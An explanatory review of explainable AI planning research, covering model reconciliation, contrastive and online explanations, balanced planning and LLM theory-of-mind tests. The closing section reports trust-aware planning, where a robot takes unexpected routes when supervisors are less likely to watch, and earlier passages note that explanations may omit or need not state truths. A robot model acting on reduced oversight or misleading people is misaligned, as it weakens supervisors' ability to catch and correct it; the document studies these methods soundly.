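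The number of differences between the models affects search time more than any of these shortcuts. In a further test with blocks, the search for a complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. Skipping groups of mistakes helped the monotonic search, which examined at most 128 of the 1,024 possible models. But ten mistakes is not many for someone who has just met a robot, and two hours is too long to wait for an explanation of why it folded its arm.

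### Answering the question that the person asked

All of this treats the question as "why this plan?", with every other plan as a possible alternative. People often have fewer alternatives in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) retell the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, petrol stations, but the person who asked presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

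The alternative a person has in mind is called the *foil*. If they name it, the agent only needs to correct their model enough that its own plan is at least as good as the foil, which is much easier to check than whether it is at least as good as every possible plan. The foil can also be a set of plans, as in "Why didn't you use the lift?", which covers every plan that uses the lift. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a person may raise another foil after hearing the answer, so the explanation can become a conversation. For example, the commander hears that her first corridor is blocked and asks about the second. An approximate explanation can also leave another plan seeming better, but in a conversation the person can ask about that plan.

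Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three planning tasks and collected the 168 questions they asked. Nearly 90% of the questions were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action at all. The person watching the Fetch wants to know this about the tuck.

Krarup and colleagues treat such a question as a constraint on the planning problem, rather than trying to correct the person, and proceed in four steps.

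1. The person asks a question, such as "Why does the robot go through waypoint 5?"
2. The system turns it into a constraint: the plan must not go through waypoint 5.
3. It adds the constraint to the planner's own model, which gives a *hypothetical model*.
4. The planner solves the hypothetical model, and the system shows the new plan next to the original.

If the new plan takes longer, the person can see how much time their suggestion would add. They can then add another constraint, drop the first, or choose the plan they prefer. The planner doesn't need a model of the person's beliefs, which removes the most doubtful assumption in model reconciliation. The person and the planner must still share a vocabulary of actions and objects, because otherwise the planner couldn't turn the question into a constraint.

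The approach also allows for the possibility that the person is right. When the robot breaks light bulbs to darken a room, model reconciliation would tell the person that the robot has trouble getting around, while model restriction would let them forbid breaking the bulbs. The planner would then go back to the blinds or the light switch. Krarup and colleagues call the whole process *plan negotiation*, and it may end with the person rejecting the planner's plan and keeping their own.

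The method is less informative about the Fetch. If the person forbids the tuck, the planner will find no plan, because in the robot's model it can't move without tucking its arm. This suggests that the tuck is unavoidable, but the person doesn't learn the reason, that moving requires a tucked arm, which is all the minimally complete explanation contains. Some people who tried the system in a later study wanted this kind of explanation, and one asked for "the logic behind the reason" for an action.

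Extra constraints rarely made the planning much harder. Krarup and colleagues took 30 problems and added up to 12 constraints to each, one at a time. The planner had five minutes to find each new plan, and it solved 20 of the problems at every stage. Its failures on the others were usually caused by one awkward constraint rather than the number of constraints. People who had the full system asked about five questions each, and only three problems became too hard before that many constraints had been added.

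Krarup and colleagues describe model restriction as a limited form of model reconciliation and think the two could work together. Someone who has a fact wrong needs a correction, especially if they might act on it. If the agent's plan ignores something the person cares about, correcting the person's model won't help, but adding a constraint on the plan will.

### When the person knows the facts but can't follow the reasoning

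Correcting the person's model doesn't help them reason about the plan, and even the agent needs a planner and a lot of computing time to establish that its plan is optimal. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues treat helping with this reasoning as a separate problem, which they call *inference reconciliation*.

The problem also gives reason to doubt that shorter explanations are easier to understand. For the Fetch, one correction leads directly to the tuck. But suppose a warehouse robot with 40 deliveries to make explains its odd route by saying that one aisle is closed. That explanation is short and may be complete, but the person would have to work out all 40 deliveries again to confirm that it is. Sreedharan and colleagues call the length of an explanation a "first approximation" of its complexity, but length doesn't measure how much the person has to work out after hearing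 it.

One way an explanation can help is by tracing the causal links from an action to the goal. The person can then see what the action is for without comparing whole plans.

The agent can also simplify the problem by using an *abstraction*, which leaves out some of the facts. To show that the Fetch can't drive untucked, the robot can ignore the block and consider only where it is and how it is holding its arm. Leaving out a fact removes the preconditions that mention it, which can't make the task harder. So if the person's alternative fails in the simple version, it will also fail in the full one. Some systems search for the simplest abstraction that rules out a given foil.

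For a long task, the agent may be able to break the problem into smaller ones. A person who can't follow why a whole plan fails may still easily see that it never reaches a point every successful plan must pass through.

An example can also help. If a person asks why the warehouse robot didn't start in the far corner, the robot can show them a plan that does and takes ten minutes longer. Krarup and colleagues' comparisons work this way. But as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, one worse plan that starts in the corner doesn't prove that all such plans are worse. The example is stronger evidence if the planner looked for the best plan of that kind.

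These replies are sensible, but they don't fully answer the objection. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that most of the techniques came from methods for making problems easier for computers, and nobody can yet predict accurately how much effort an explanation will demand of a person. What simplifies a problem for a planner may well simplify it for a person too, but these methods don't test that assumption.

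### Beyond ordinary plans

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, apply the idea of correcting only what matters beyond plans, to any two sets of logical statements. The agent's statements imply a conclusion that the person's don't. The task is to find the smallest addition to the person's statements that makes the conclusion follow. If some of the person's statements contradict the agent's, the algorithm first removes as few of them as it can.

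In one example, the agent knows five things: *a* or *b* is true; if *b* then *c*; *c* is false; if *b* then *d*; and *d* is false. It follows that *b* is false, so *a* must be true. If the person knows only that *c* is false, the statements "*a* or *b*" and "if *b* then *c*" are enough to convince them that *a* is true.

The algorithm looks for the smallest successful explanation, starting with no statements. If *a* could still be false after an attempt, the algorithm looks for a small group of the agent's statements such that *a* could still be false even if the person accepted all the others. Any successful explanation must include at least one statement from that group. The algorithm then tries the smallest set with at least one statement from every group found so far. The first set that works is as small as possible, because any smaller set would miss one of the groups.

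This lets the algorithm skip many combinations that can't work, whereas the 2017 search tries sets of corrections in order of size. Vasileiou and colleagues report that the algorithm is much faster than the 2017 search when explanations are long or the two models are very different. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is still hard. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which roughly means that even checking a correct answer could be hard for the agent.

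Other extensions deal with chance. In a *Markov decision process*, an action can have several outcomes with different probabilities, so the agent needs a policy rather than a fixed plan. Sreedharan and colleagues point to a 2019 version of model reconciliation for such tasks. Other methods explain the policy itself. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues includes some that count how often an action leads to valuable states, and others that break the action's total value into parts a person can understand, to show what the agent gains and gives up.

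An explanation can also be an argument. The same survey describes an academic advising system that Dodson, Mattei and colleagues built in 2013. The system generates plain-English arguments for a choice, showing which desirable options the choice would open up later and how similar choices turned out in past cases. A student can weigh these arguments without solving the decision problem themselves.

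*Hybrid systems* combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a car's speed or the water level in a tank. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), applies both approaches to these systems. When there is a plan, the person's question becomes a constraint, as it does for Krarup and colleagues. The person can ask, for example, why an action happens before a certain time or why the plan takes as long as it does. When there is no plan, Sarwar uses model reconciliation to explain why the task is impossible. The method looks for a set of constraints that can't all hold together, but could if any one of them were dropped, and uses this set to update the person's model.

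First, though, the agent has to know that the task is impossible. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. If a planner finds no plan after the person has forbidden an action, the action may be essential, or the planner may have missed a plan that avoids it. Sarwar therefore adds a separate analysis that tries to prove that the goal can't be reached within a set bound, so that the agent doesn't present a failed search as proof that the task is impossible.

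## How can an agent find out what a person expects?

An agent has to start from the person's model of it to find the smallest set of corrections that explains its plan. The early experiments on model reconciliation gave the agent that model. A robot that works with people has to estimate it, and can't do so only by watching them.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that when people do a task, they show how they see their own abilities (M^H), not what they believe about the agent's (M_h^R). Someone who carries a hundred blocks across a warehouse never tucks an arm first, because people don't topple over when they walk with an arm out. The Fetch can't learn from a recording of this whether that person would expect a robot to tuck its arm. Some people may assume that the robot works as they do, so that the two models match, but the robot can't rely on that.

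The robot could ask people instead, as Kulkarni and colleagues did when they questioned drivers about a self-driving car. But few people would answer a question about every statement in a planning model before the robot does a task as simple as moving a block.

A simple way for an agent to estimate what a person expects is to list the actions they would expect next. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a household robot that has, for each action, a set of actions that a user would expect to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it. Each user can have their own sets, since someone who told the robot to clean the kitchen expects it to go there, while someone else in the house may not. The robot can use these sets to predict that an action will surprise someone, but not to identify the mistaken belief that makes it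 surprising.

### Models with uncertain parts

An agent often knows only some of what a person believes. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati represent this uncertainty with an *annotated model*, a planning model that marks some items, such as preconditions or starting facts, as merely possible. Each of these items may or may not be in the person's actual model, so k uncertain items give 2^k possible models.

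In one search-and-rescue example, the robot knows that the commander's model can differ from its own in only four ways. She may be wrong about whether each of two paths is open, whether the robot can use its hands, or whether it needs its hands to clear rubble. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models, one of which is hers.

Each uncertain item f has a probability p(f) of being in the person's model. To get the probability of a whole model, we multiply p(f) for every uncertain item it contains and 1 − p(f) for every one it leaves out. The *robustness* of an explanation ℰ is then the total probability of the models in which it works:

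R(ℰ) = sum of P(M) over every possible model M where C(π\*, M + ℰ) = C\*(M + ℰ).

Suppose the Fetch is sure the person doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person knowing that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, and 0.5 to them knowing that moving requires a lowered torso. It considers telling them only that moving requires a tucked arm.

| Knows that tucking lowers the torso | Knows that moving requires a lowered torso | Probability | What the person then expects before the move |
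|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | A tuck |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | A tuck |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | A tuck and a crouch |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | A tuck |

The explanation fails only in the third row, so its robustness is 0.9.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that knowing one fact makes a person no more likely to know another. That is doubtful here, because someone who has read in the manual that the torso must be down has probably also read that tucking lowers it. The third row would then be less likely than the calculated probability. Sreedharan and colleagues treat these probabilities as the doubt that remains after an agent has learned a model of the person, and they leave the learning to future work.

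*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends the idea from plans to sets of logical statements, where the agent is unsure which statements the person believes. It still treats the agent's own statements as certain, and describes reconciling two uncertain sets as a significant challenge for later work.

### Explanations that work in every possible model

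Researchers call an explanation with a robustness of 1 *conformant*. The Fetch can give one by adding a second correction, which tells the person that tucking lowers the torso. The person then expects a tuck and nothing else, whichever row of the table described their beliefs at the start. A conformant explanation always exists, because in the worst case the agent can reveal every difference between the models.

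An agent could look for a separate explanation for each possible model, but this is slow, and the separate explanations may not agree with one another. Sreedharan and colleagues found that it only needs to test two models:

- The *most permissive* model settles every doubt in the way that makes the task easiest. It leaves out all the uncertain preconditions and uncertain goals, and all the uncertain effects that make a fact false. It includes all the uncertain starting facts and all the uncertain effects that make a fact true.
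- The *least permissive* model settles every doubt the other way.

If the agent's plan is valid in the least permissive model, it is valid in all of them. If it is also optimal in the most permissive model, no possible model has a better plan, because any plan that works in a stricter model also works in the most permissive one. So the agent needs only one slow test for optimality and one quick test for validity.

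In the most permissive model of the Fetch, tucking lowers the torso and moving doesn't require it to be low, while in the least permissive model, tucking doesn't lower the torso and moving requires it to be low. With only the correction about the tucked arm, the robot's plan is optimal in the first model but invalid in the second, because the torso is still up when the robot tries to move. Adding the second correction fixes this.

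The shortcut saves more time as the number of possible models grows. With two models, it took 11 seconds, about as long as explaining each one separately. With sixteen, it took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for separate explanations.

A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. In the search-and-rescue example, the robot tells the commander that it can't use its hands and that one of the paths isn't clear. It also tells her that it needs its hands to clear rubble, which she already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues worry that redundant corrections will annoy people and make them trust the robot less.

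The same method can produce one explanation for several people. The agent builds a single annotated model, in which it marks an item as certain if everyone believes it and uncertain if only some do. In a second search-and-rescue example, the commander outside and a colleague inside the building are both wrong about two paths, and the colleague is also wrong about a third. The robot gives both people all three corrections, although the commander doesn't need the last one. This takes less computing than producing a separate explanation for each person, but with a large team, everyone would have to listen to corrections meant for someone else.

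### Asking before explaining

An agent can avoid telling people what they already know by asking them first. A *conditional explanation* is a set of instructions for what to ask or say next, depending on the answers so far. For the Fetch, it could go like this:

1. Ask whether the person thinks that moving requires a lowered torso.
2. If they don't, tell them that moving requires a tucked arm, and stop.
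3. If they do, ask whether they think that tucking the arm lowers the torso.
4. If they don't, tell them that it does. If they do, there is nothing to explain.

The robot makes at most one correction, whereas the conformant explanation always contains two. But answering questions also takes the person time. With the probabilities above, the robot asks 1.5 questions and makes 0.6 corrections on average, so the person deals with 2.1 messages instead of two.

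To decide whether a question is worth asking, the search adds up the costs that would follow each answer, but gives less weight to the worse one:

score = (cost after the better answer) + γ × (cost after the worse answer).

If each correction adds 1 to the score and γ is 0.4, the Fetch robot's second question scores 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The first question scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score of 2 for giving both corrections. At γ = 1, the first question also scores 2, so the robot would gain nothing by asking it. The formula adds no penalty for asking questions and leaves out the probability of each answer, even though the agent has an estimate of it.

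Sreedharan and colleagues tested both methods on 15 problems from three standard planning tasks. They simulated the people by deleting five random items from each planning model and marking other items as uncertain. Asking up to three questions shortened the explanation by one correction in seven problems and didn't change its length in the other eight. Asking questions also increased the computing time in all but one problem. In a quicker version, the agent stops at the first explanation that would work if its guesses about the person were right, then asks the person whether they are. This took 2 to 27 seconds, while the full search for questions took up to 298.

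The method also assumes that asking a question doesn't change the person's beliefs. In the published example, the robot asks the commander, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" Anyone who hears this will conclude that the path has collapsed, whatever they thought before. The Fetch has the same problem. If its first question makes the person suspect that the torso has to be down, the correction in step 2 may no longer be enough.

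If the person answers yes to both of the Fetch's questions, the robot says nothing more, and the person still believes it could safely drive with its arm out. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that using a person's ignorance to keep an explanation short could count as lying by omission.

### Learning which messages help

All of these methods need at least a rough model of the person. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) do without one in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, reasoning that people can point out the steps that surprise them even if they can't say what a robot should do.

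In one example, a warehouse robot carries packages to a chute and sometimes makes a detour to a docking station, where it recharges its battery and has to take fragile boxes for inspection. When a new employee marks the detour as puzzling, the robot can't determine from this alone what the employee has got wrong. Explaining that the station recharges batteries won't help someone who thinks the battery is already full.

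The robot therefore learns from earlier observers which messages help:

1. Designers write a list of messages, each stating a fact from the robot's model in plain words.
2. People see some of the messages, watch the robot, and say whether each step makes sense.
3. A program learns to predict their answers from the step and the messages they have seen.
4. To explain a new piece of behaviour, the robot chooses the set of messages that minimises the cost of the messages plus α times the number of steps that the program predicts will still puzzle people.

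This resembles the labelling method that Zhang and colleagues used to find explicable plans, but here the predicted labels can change as the person learns more. The program also processes each step separately from its neighbours.

The researchers recruited 45 people online and told them all the same basic facts so that they would start with similar beliefs. Each person watched the robot eight times and received a new message after the first viewing. A decision tree trained on their answers had an average score of 0.935 on answers held back from training. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps puzzled people, because if most steps made sense to everyone, a program that always predicted "makes sense" would also score well. The researchers also left out seven people who found nothing puzzling on the first viewing, which made the remaining 38 more alike than ordinary users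 would be.

The tree predicted that people would find the detour to the station puzzling at first, but that a single message saying fragile boxes need to be inspected there would be enough. People who heard this could work out that the box must be fragile. The learned explanation was therefore shorter than the minimally complete explanation, which was supposed to be the shortest possible. The minimally complete explanation would also have stated that the box is fragile, because it takes no account of what people can infer.

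The method relies on new users having much the same beliefs as the people who supplied the labels. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups, learning a separate labeller for each group, and using a new person's reactions to identify that person's group. They also note that the method does not require the messages to be true.

### Assuming that the person has a simpler model

An agent with no earlier users to learn from can still make a reasonable guess. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) assume that the person's model is the agent's own model with some facts left out. They call the method HELM.

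Designers first list the facts that a person might not know. Each combination of missing facts gives a simpler version of the agent's model. HELM arranges these versions in a *lattice*. The full model is at the bottom, and each step up removes one fact, with the simplest versions at the top.

The agent uses the alternative a person suggests to work out where they might be in the lattice. In one example, a Mars rover needs its battery above 75% to sample a rock, so it plans to go back to its lander and recharge first. An operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The rover can rule out every version in the lattice in which the operator's suggestion would fail, since the operator evidently thinks it would work. An engineer might instead ask why the rover doesn't charge from its solar cells on the way, which would show that they already know about its energy needs.

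Several versions of the task usually remain, and the rover plans its explanation for the simplest one. It looks for the smallest set of missing facts that would make the suggestion fail. Here it needs only one, that certain actions require the battery to be above 75%. The explanation will also work for the real operator, who may know more than the rover assumes, because a suggestion that fails in a simplified version of a task also fails in more detailed ones.

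If a person suggests several alternatives, ruling them all out may take more than one fact. Finding the smallest set of facts that does this is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) report that a greedy algorithm finds a set close to the smallest.

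The same paper shows why the level of detail matters. A rover may have two good reasons to return to its base: it has to drop off samples, and its motors need recalibrating every 20 miles. An operator may find the first reason easier to understand, while an engineer may find the second more useful.

The person watching the Fetch doesn't quite fit HELM's assumption that people have a simplified model of the task. A simplified model would leave out the arm's position altogether, but this person knows that tucking changes it and just doesn't know that moving depends on it. Sreedharan and colleagues say that the method can still show why a suggestion fails when a person is wrong about a fact rather than unaware of it. But the agent then needs another way to defend its own plan, such as letting the person ask about any step they think is impossible.

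*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for explaining things in simplified terms. The researchers asked 20 people to explain why one plan was worse than another, or why a problem had become impossible to solve. Each person answered eight questions about tasks such as delivering packages and collecting samples with a rover. The researchers then checked whether each explanation matched a simplified version of the task, and found that people do explain in this way. For example, the explanation that one truck takes longer because it is too heavy for a bridge matches a version of the task with no weight limit, where the difference disappears. But the participants had full descriptions of the tasks, so the study shows how people explain a plan they understand, not whether someone who is puzzled has a simplified model in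 mind.

### Can a language model stand in for the person?

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a robot might be able to use one to predict how an observer would see its plan. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this idea with the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo available in late 2023. They wrote 20 short situations, covering four kinds of behaviour in each of five settings. In one, a Fetch robot picks up a block that it has to take either left or right, then takes a step to the left. The question is whether an observer would find this legible, meaning it shows where the robot is going.

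A hundred people answered the same questions, 20 for each setting. GPT-4's answers to the plain questions were distributed much like people's, although a comparison over 20 situations would detect only a large difference. People also tended to agree with GPT-4's reasons. On average, they rated its reasoning about legible behaviour 4.23 out of 5, but its reasoning about explicable behaviour only 3.47. An agent has to judge whether its behaviour is explicable to decide whether its plan needs explaining.

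The researchers then changed the questions in small ways. First, they added a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a label on the robot saying that it isn't legible. GPT-4 became less accurate for all four kinds of behaviour. Next, they added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot, and offered "can't say" as an answer, which was now always correct. GPT-4 chose it in only one of the 20 situations.

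The second failure resembles a wrong answer on the Sally-Anne test. The question described what the robot did, and GPT-4 seems to have based its answer on that description rather than on what the observer could know. If a robot gave such a model its plan and its reason for tucking its arm, the model might rate the plan as sensible, even though a person watching, who doesn't know the reason, would still be puzzled.

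Verma and colleagues also asked GPT-4 each question ten times and found that its answers changed, which they take as further evidence that it has no real theory of mind. But the results they highlight come from the setting that makes its output most random, so some changes were to be expected.

The researchers conclude that these abilities are an illusion, citing earlier work in which even one failure on such a test is decisive. People would not meet that standard either. In a follow-up, 20 new participants watched a video of the Fetch taking its step to the left. When the label was too small to read, 85% still called the behaviour legible, compared with 90% when there was no label. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% correctly chose "can't say" and the rest said "no". People did far better than GPT-4, but this comparison covers only one of the 20 situations. The researchers also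 gave frames from the blurred video to a version of GPT-4 that could process images. It reported that it couldn't see the robot, but still got the question wrong.

These results are for models from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The tests are still useful, because a model can do well on the plain questions without keeping track of what the observer knows. Even a model that passed them would predict only how a typical observer sees the robot. But the search-and-rescue commander has an old map and has heard only some of the robot's reports. The robot would have to describe this to the language model, and the prediction could be no better than the robot's record of what she has seen and heard.

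## When should an agent explain, and when should it conform?

Conforming takes extra effort from the agent and explaining takes up people's attention, so the better choice depends on the task and on how busy the people are. In *balanced planning*, the agent makes this choice while it is still planning, so it can choose a slightly worse plan that is much easier to explain.

Sreedharan and colleagues give every combination of a plan π and an explanation ℰ a single cost, and the agent looks for the combination that costs least:

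α × C(π) + β × C(ℰ) + γ × C_IE(π, M_h^R + ℰ).

The first term is the cost of carrying out the plan. The second is the cost of communicating, which ideally includes both the agent's effort in giving the explanation and the person's effort in understanding it. The third is a penalty for whatever still looks wrong to the person after the explanation, and it grows as the plan's explicability score falls. A designer has to choose the weights α, β and γ, which put the three terms on a common scale.

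### A route through a damaged building

In the book's example, a search-and-rescue robot has to cross a damaged building while its commander follows from outside with an old map. She expects it to take a corridor, not knowing that the last stretch is blocked. The robot's best route goes through a clear passage that she thinks fire has closed. To justify this route, the robot has to correct both of her mistakes.

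The robot could also take a third route, where it has to clear some rubble. The commander knows about the rubble and that the robot can clear it, so she can see that this route would work. But she will still wonder why the robot doesn't just use the corridor, so there is a penalty if it doesn't explain its choice.

Suppose the robot must explain fully or not at all, and all three weights are 1. The numbers below are invented.

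| | Best route, with explanation | Rubble route, without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the route | 10 | 14 |
| Corrections needed | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty for what still looks wrong | 0 | 2 |
| Total at 4 per correction | 18 | 16 |
| Total at 2 per correction | 14 | 16 |

The robot clears the rubble and says nothing if each correction carries a penalty of 4, but takes its best route and explains if the penalty is 2. The two options are equal at 3, so a poor radio link or a busy commander could raise the penalty enough to change the robot's route.

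A designer may decide that the robot's route should not look wrong once the robot has explained itself. The rubble route then also needs one correction, which is that the corridor is blocked. The rubble route costs 14 plus one correction and the best route costs 10 plus two corrections, so the robot clears the rubble only if a correction costs more than 4.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) took this stricter approach. Its method considers only plans that are optimal in the person's corrected model. Among these, it minimises the number of corrections plus a weight times the robot's extra work. With a weight of zero, the robot accepts any amount of extra work to shorten the explanation. It may still have to explain something, because the plan the person expects may be impossible, as it is for the Fetch.

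Twenty-seven people played the commander in a game that tested the trade-off between explaining and conforming. Each person saw routes on 12 maps and had to say whether each route was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The table gives the average for each kind of plan.

| Plan | Corrections in the explanation | Cost to the robot |
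|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the person's map | None | 16 |

People asked for explanations of balanced plans about as often as they did for the robot's best plans, although this result rests on only 25 balanced plans. That makes sense, since both kinds of plan look wrong until the robot explains them. Compromising with a balanced plan did make the explanations shorter.

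When the route was already the best one on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which penalized mistakes much more than asking, and partly to people being imperfect planners. Even an agent that conforms perfectly may therefore have to explain itself to someone who can't tell that it has conformed. Some players asked far more often than others, so the researchers suggest learning the weight for each person.

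### Planning what to say along with what to do

The 2017 method is slow because it searches through versions of the person's model. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) instead treats telling the person something as another action the robot can take, which turns the whole problem into an ordinary planning problem.

1. Make two copies of every fact, one for what is true and one for what the person believes.
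2. For every difference between the two models, add a switch that records whether the robot has corrected it.
3. For every possible correction, add an *explanatory action* that flips the switch and has its own cost.
4. Allow a physical action only if its preconditions hold in the robot's own model and the person would also think it possible, given the corrections so far.

The switches affect the fourth step. If a precondition is in both models, it must be true and the person must believe it is true. If it is only in the robot's model, the person's belief matters only after the robot tells them about it. If it is only in the person's model, their belief matters until the robot tells them it isn't a precondition.

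For example, once the Fetch has told the person that moving requires a tucked arm, the planner must also make sure the person believes the arm is tucked before the robot moves. The planner can now return a plan such as "explain, pick up, tuck, move, put down". The researchers call this a *self-explaining plan* because some of its actions help people understand the others.

So far, this guarantees only that the plan looks possible, not that it looks sensible. In the damaged building, the robot would tell the commander that the passage is clear but not that the corridor is blocked. She would accept that the robot's route works but still think the corridor is better.

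The planner therefore also checks, whenever it reaches the goal, whether the person's corrected model contains a better plan. If it does, the planner either rejects its own plan or adds the penalty. This is the same slow test for optimality that model reconciliation uses, but the planner never has to repeat it for the same set of corrections.

The designer can also make sure that the robot always follows its best plan by setting the costs of explaining so low that all possible corrections together cost no more than the difference in cost between that plan and the next best one.

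Sreedharan and colleagues compared the new method with an approximate version of the older search on 75 problems from five standard planning tasks. The new method solved 39 within the time limit and the older one 22. Much of the difference came from a task with lifts, where the new method solved all 15 problems and the older one solved one. Both methods left many problems unsolved, even though the simulated people differed from the robot in at most ten places.

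### Actions that explain themselves

A robot can correct a person's mistaken belief through its actions, without saying anything. The commander wrongly thinks that a door in the damaged building is locked. If she sees the robot open it, she will know that it was unlocked.

The planner can use this with a simple rule. In the robot's model, the door opens only if it is unlocked, so when it opens, the planner records that the commander now believes both that the door is open and that it was unlocked. The second belief is a correction that requires no action beyond opening the door.

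In the 2019 paper's demonstration, most actions cost 10, going through the door costs 20 and clearing the rubble costs 50. When each correction costs 1, the robot takes its best route and gives both corrections, for a total of 82. When each correction costs 100, that route and its corrections would cost 280, so the robot goes through the door instead and tells the commander only that the corridor is blocked. In a third version, the robot can accept a penalty for a plan that doesn't look optimal, and it goes through the door without explaining anything.

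This works only if the commander is watching and draws the right conclusion. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest limiting the rule to simple cases, so that the robot doesn't rely on people to reason backwards through a whole plan. The correction also comes late. Until the door opens, the robot seems to be heading for a locked door, and a nervous commander might stop it.

### Before, during or after acting

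A robot that needs approval for a plan has to explain it beforehand, because the person can't yet see what its actions do. If the person is watching it act, it needn't explain the effects they can see. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it still explain an action before first using it, so the person doesn't have to revise what they thought about earlier steps. A robot that waits until it has finished to explain can answer the questions people ask instead of predicting them. But by then a supervisor may have stopped it, or it may have done something the supervisor would have forbidden.

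Explaining everything beforehand can also be too much to take in. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Mark, whose voice assistant helps him get ready for work. One day he has no coffee beans, his car is broken, and he has an early meeting and a presentation near lunchtime. The assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee and the car when it is time to call a taxi, rather than telling him everything when he wakes up.

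But the parts of an explanation can interfere with one another. If the Fetch tucks its arm, moves, and only then mentions that its torso had to be down, the person may decide that the move they just watched was impossible. Zakershahrak and colleagues developed three ways to divide an explanation that handle such problems differently.

- **Matching everything so far.** Each part must make the robot's actions up to that point agree with the plan the person would expect, and no later part may upset this agreement.
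- **Matching the next action.** Only the next action has to agree. This assumes that a busy person won't go back and question earlier actions.
- **Matching any good plan.** The person may know several equally good plans, and it is enough if one of them starts with the robot's actions.

To check the last condition, the robot solves two planning problems in the person's model. It finds the best plan overall, and then the best plan that begins with the robot's own actions. If the two plans are equally good, the person has no reason to object yet, and the robot can carry on without explaining.

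In simulations of ten problems, each part contained between one and two corrections on average, while the full explanations contained three to six. The first method usually needed at least as many corrections in total as the full explanation. The third always needed fewer, which shouldn't be possible if the full explanation was the shortest complete one. The search for the full explanation seems to have continued until the person would expect exactly the robot's plan, rather than stopping once that plan was one of several equally good ones.

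The researchers then recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover. The instructions left out some of the rover's limits, such as its small storage space and the need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. People had to judge which of the rover's 30 actions were questionable while also solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random and didn't belong in the plan.

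| How the rover explained itself | Actions judged correctly | Actions called questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Split at random | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Matching everything so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Matching the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Matching any good plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

All three methods did significantly better than explaining everything at the start, and people also reported a lower workload. Splitting the same explanation at random did worse than giving it all at once, so shorter messages weren't enough, and people had to hear each part when it was relevant. The three methods didn't differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show whether people look back and question earlier actions.

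Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the smaller number of questioned actions as greater trust. But they had excluded everyone who missed either of the two random actions. The remaining 94 people had caught both, so the table shows how often people raised false alarms. It can't show whether well-timed explanations also made people more willing to accept a real mistake, because anyone who accepted one had been excluded.

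### When people stop watching

All the methods so far treat each task as the first that the person and the robot have done together. People who have worked with a robot for months may not need an explanation for every odd step, and may not even be watching. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) use this in *Trust-Aware Planning* to decide when a robot can act unexpectedly.

The robot works for a supervisor whose trust has several levels. The supervisor watches the next task with probability ω, which falls as trust rises. If the robot carries out a plan the supervisor finds perfectly explicable, trust rises one level. If it carries out a surprising plan, one of three things happens.

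- With probability 1 − ω, the supervisor isn't watching, finds that the robot has finished the job, and trusts it more.
- With probability ω × p, the supervisor watches, and trust stays the same.
- With probability ω × (1 − p), the supervisor watches, and trust goes down one level.

Here p is higher for plans closer to what the supervisor expects. A supervisor who sees a surprising plan may also stop the robot, in which case the robot has wasted its effort and failed the task.

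One of their tasks shows how the choice depends on trust. The robot has to bring coffee to a room, which costs 12 by the route the supervisor expects and 6 by the robot's best route. In their data, people watched about 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. Suppose that being stopped costs the robot 20, which is an invented number. At the lowest level of trust, the best route has an expected cost of 0.28 × 6 + 0.72 × 20, or about 16. That is more than 12, so the robot does better to conform. At the highest level, the expected cost falls to 0.77 × 6 + 0.23 × 20, or about 9, and the robot does better to take its best route.

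The full method also counts the effect on later tasks, because trust the robot gains now lets it take more efficient routes later. In most settings the researchers tried, the robot did what people expected at the two lower levels of trust and what was best by its own model at the two higher ones.

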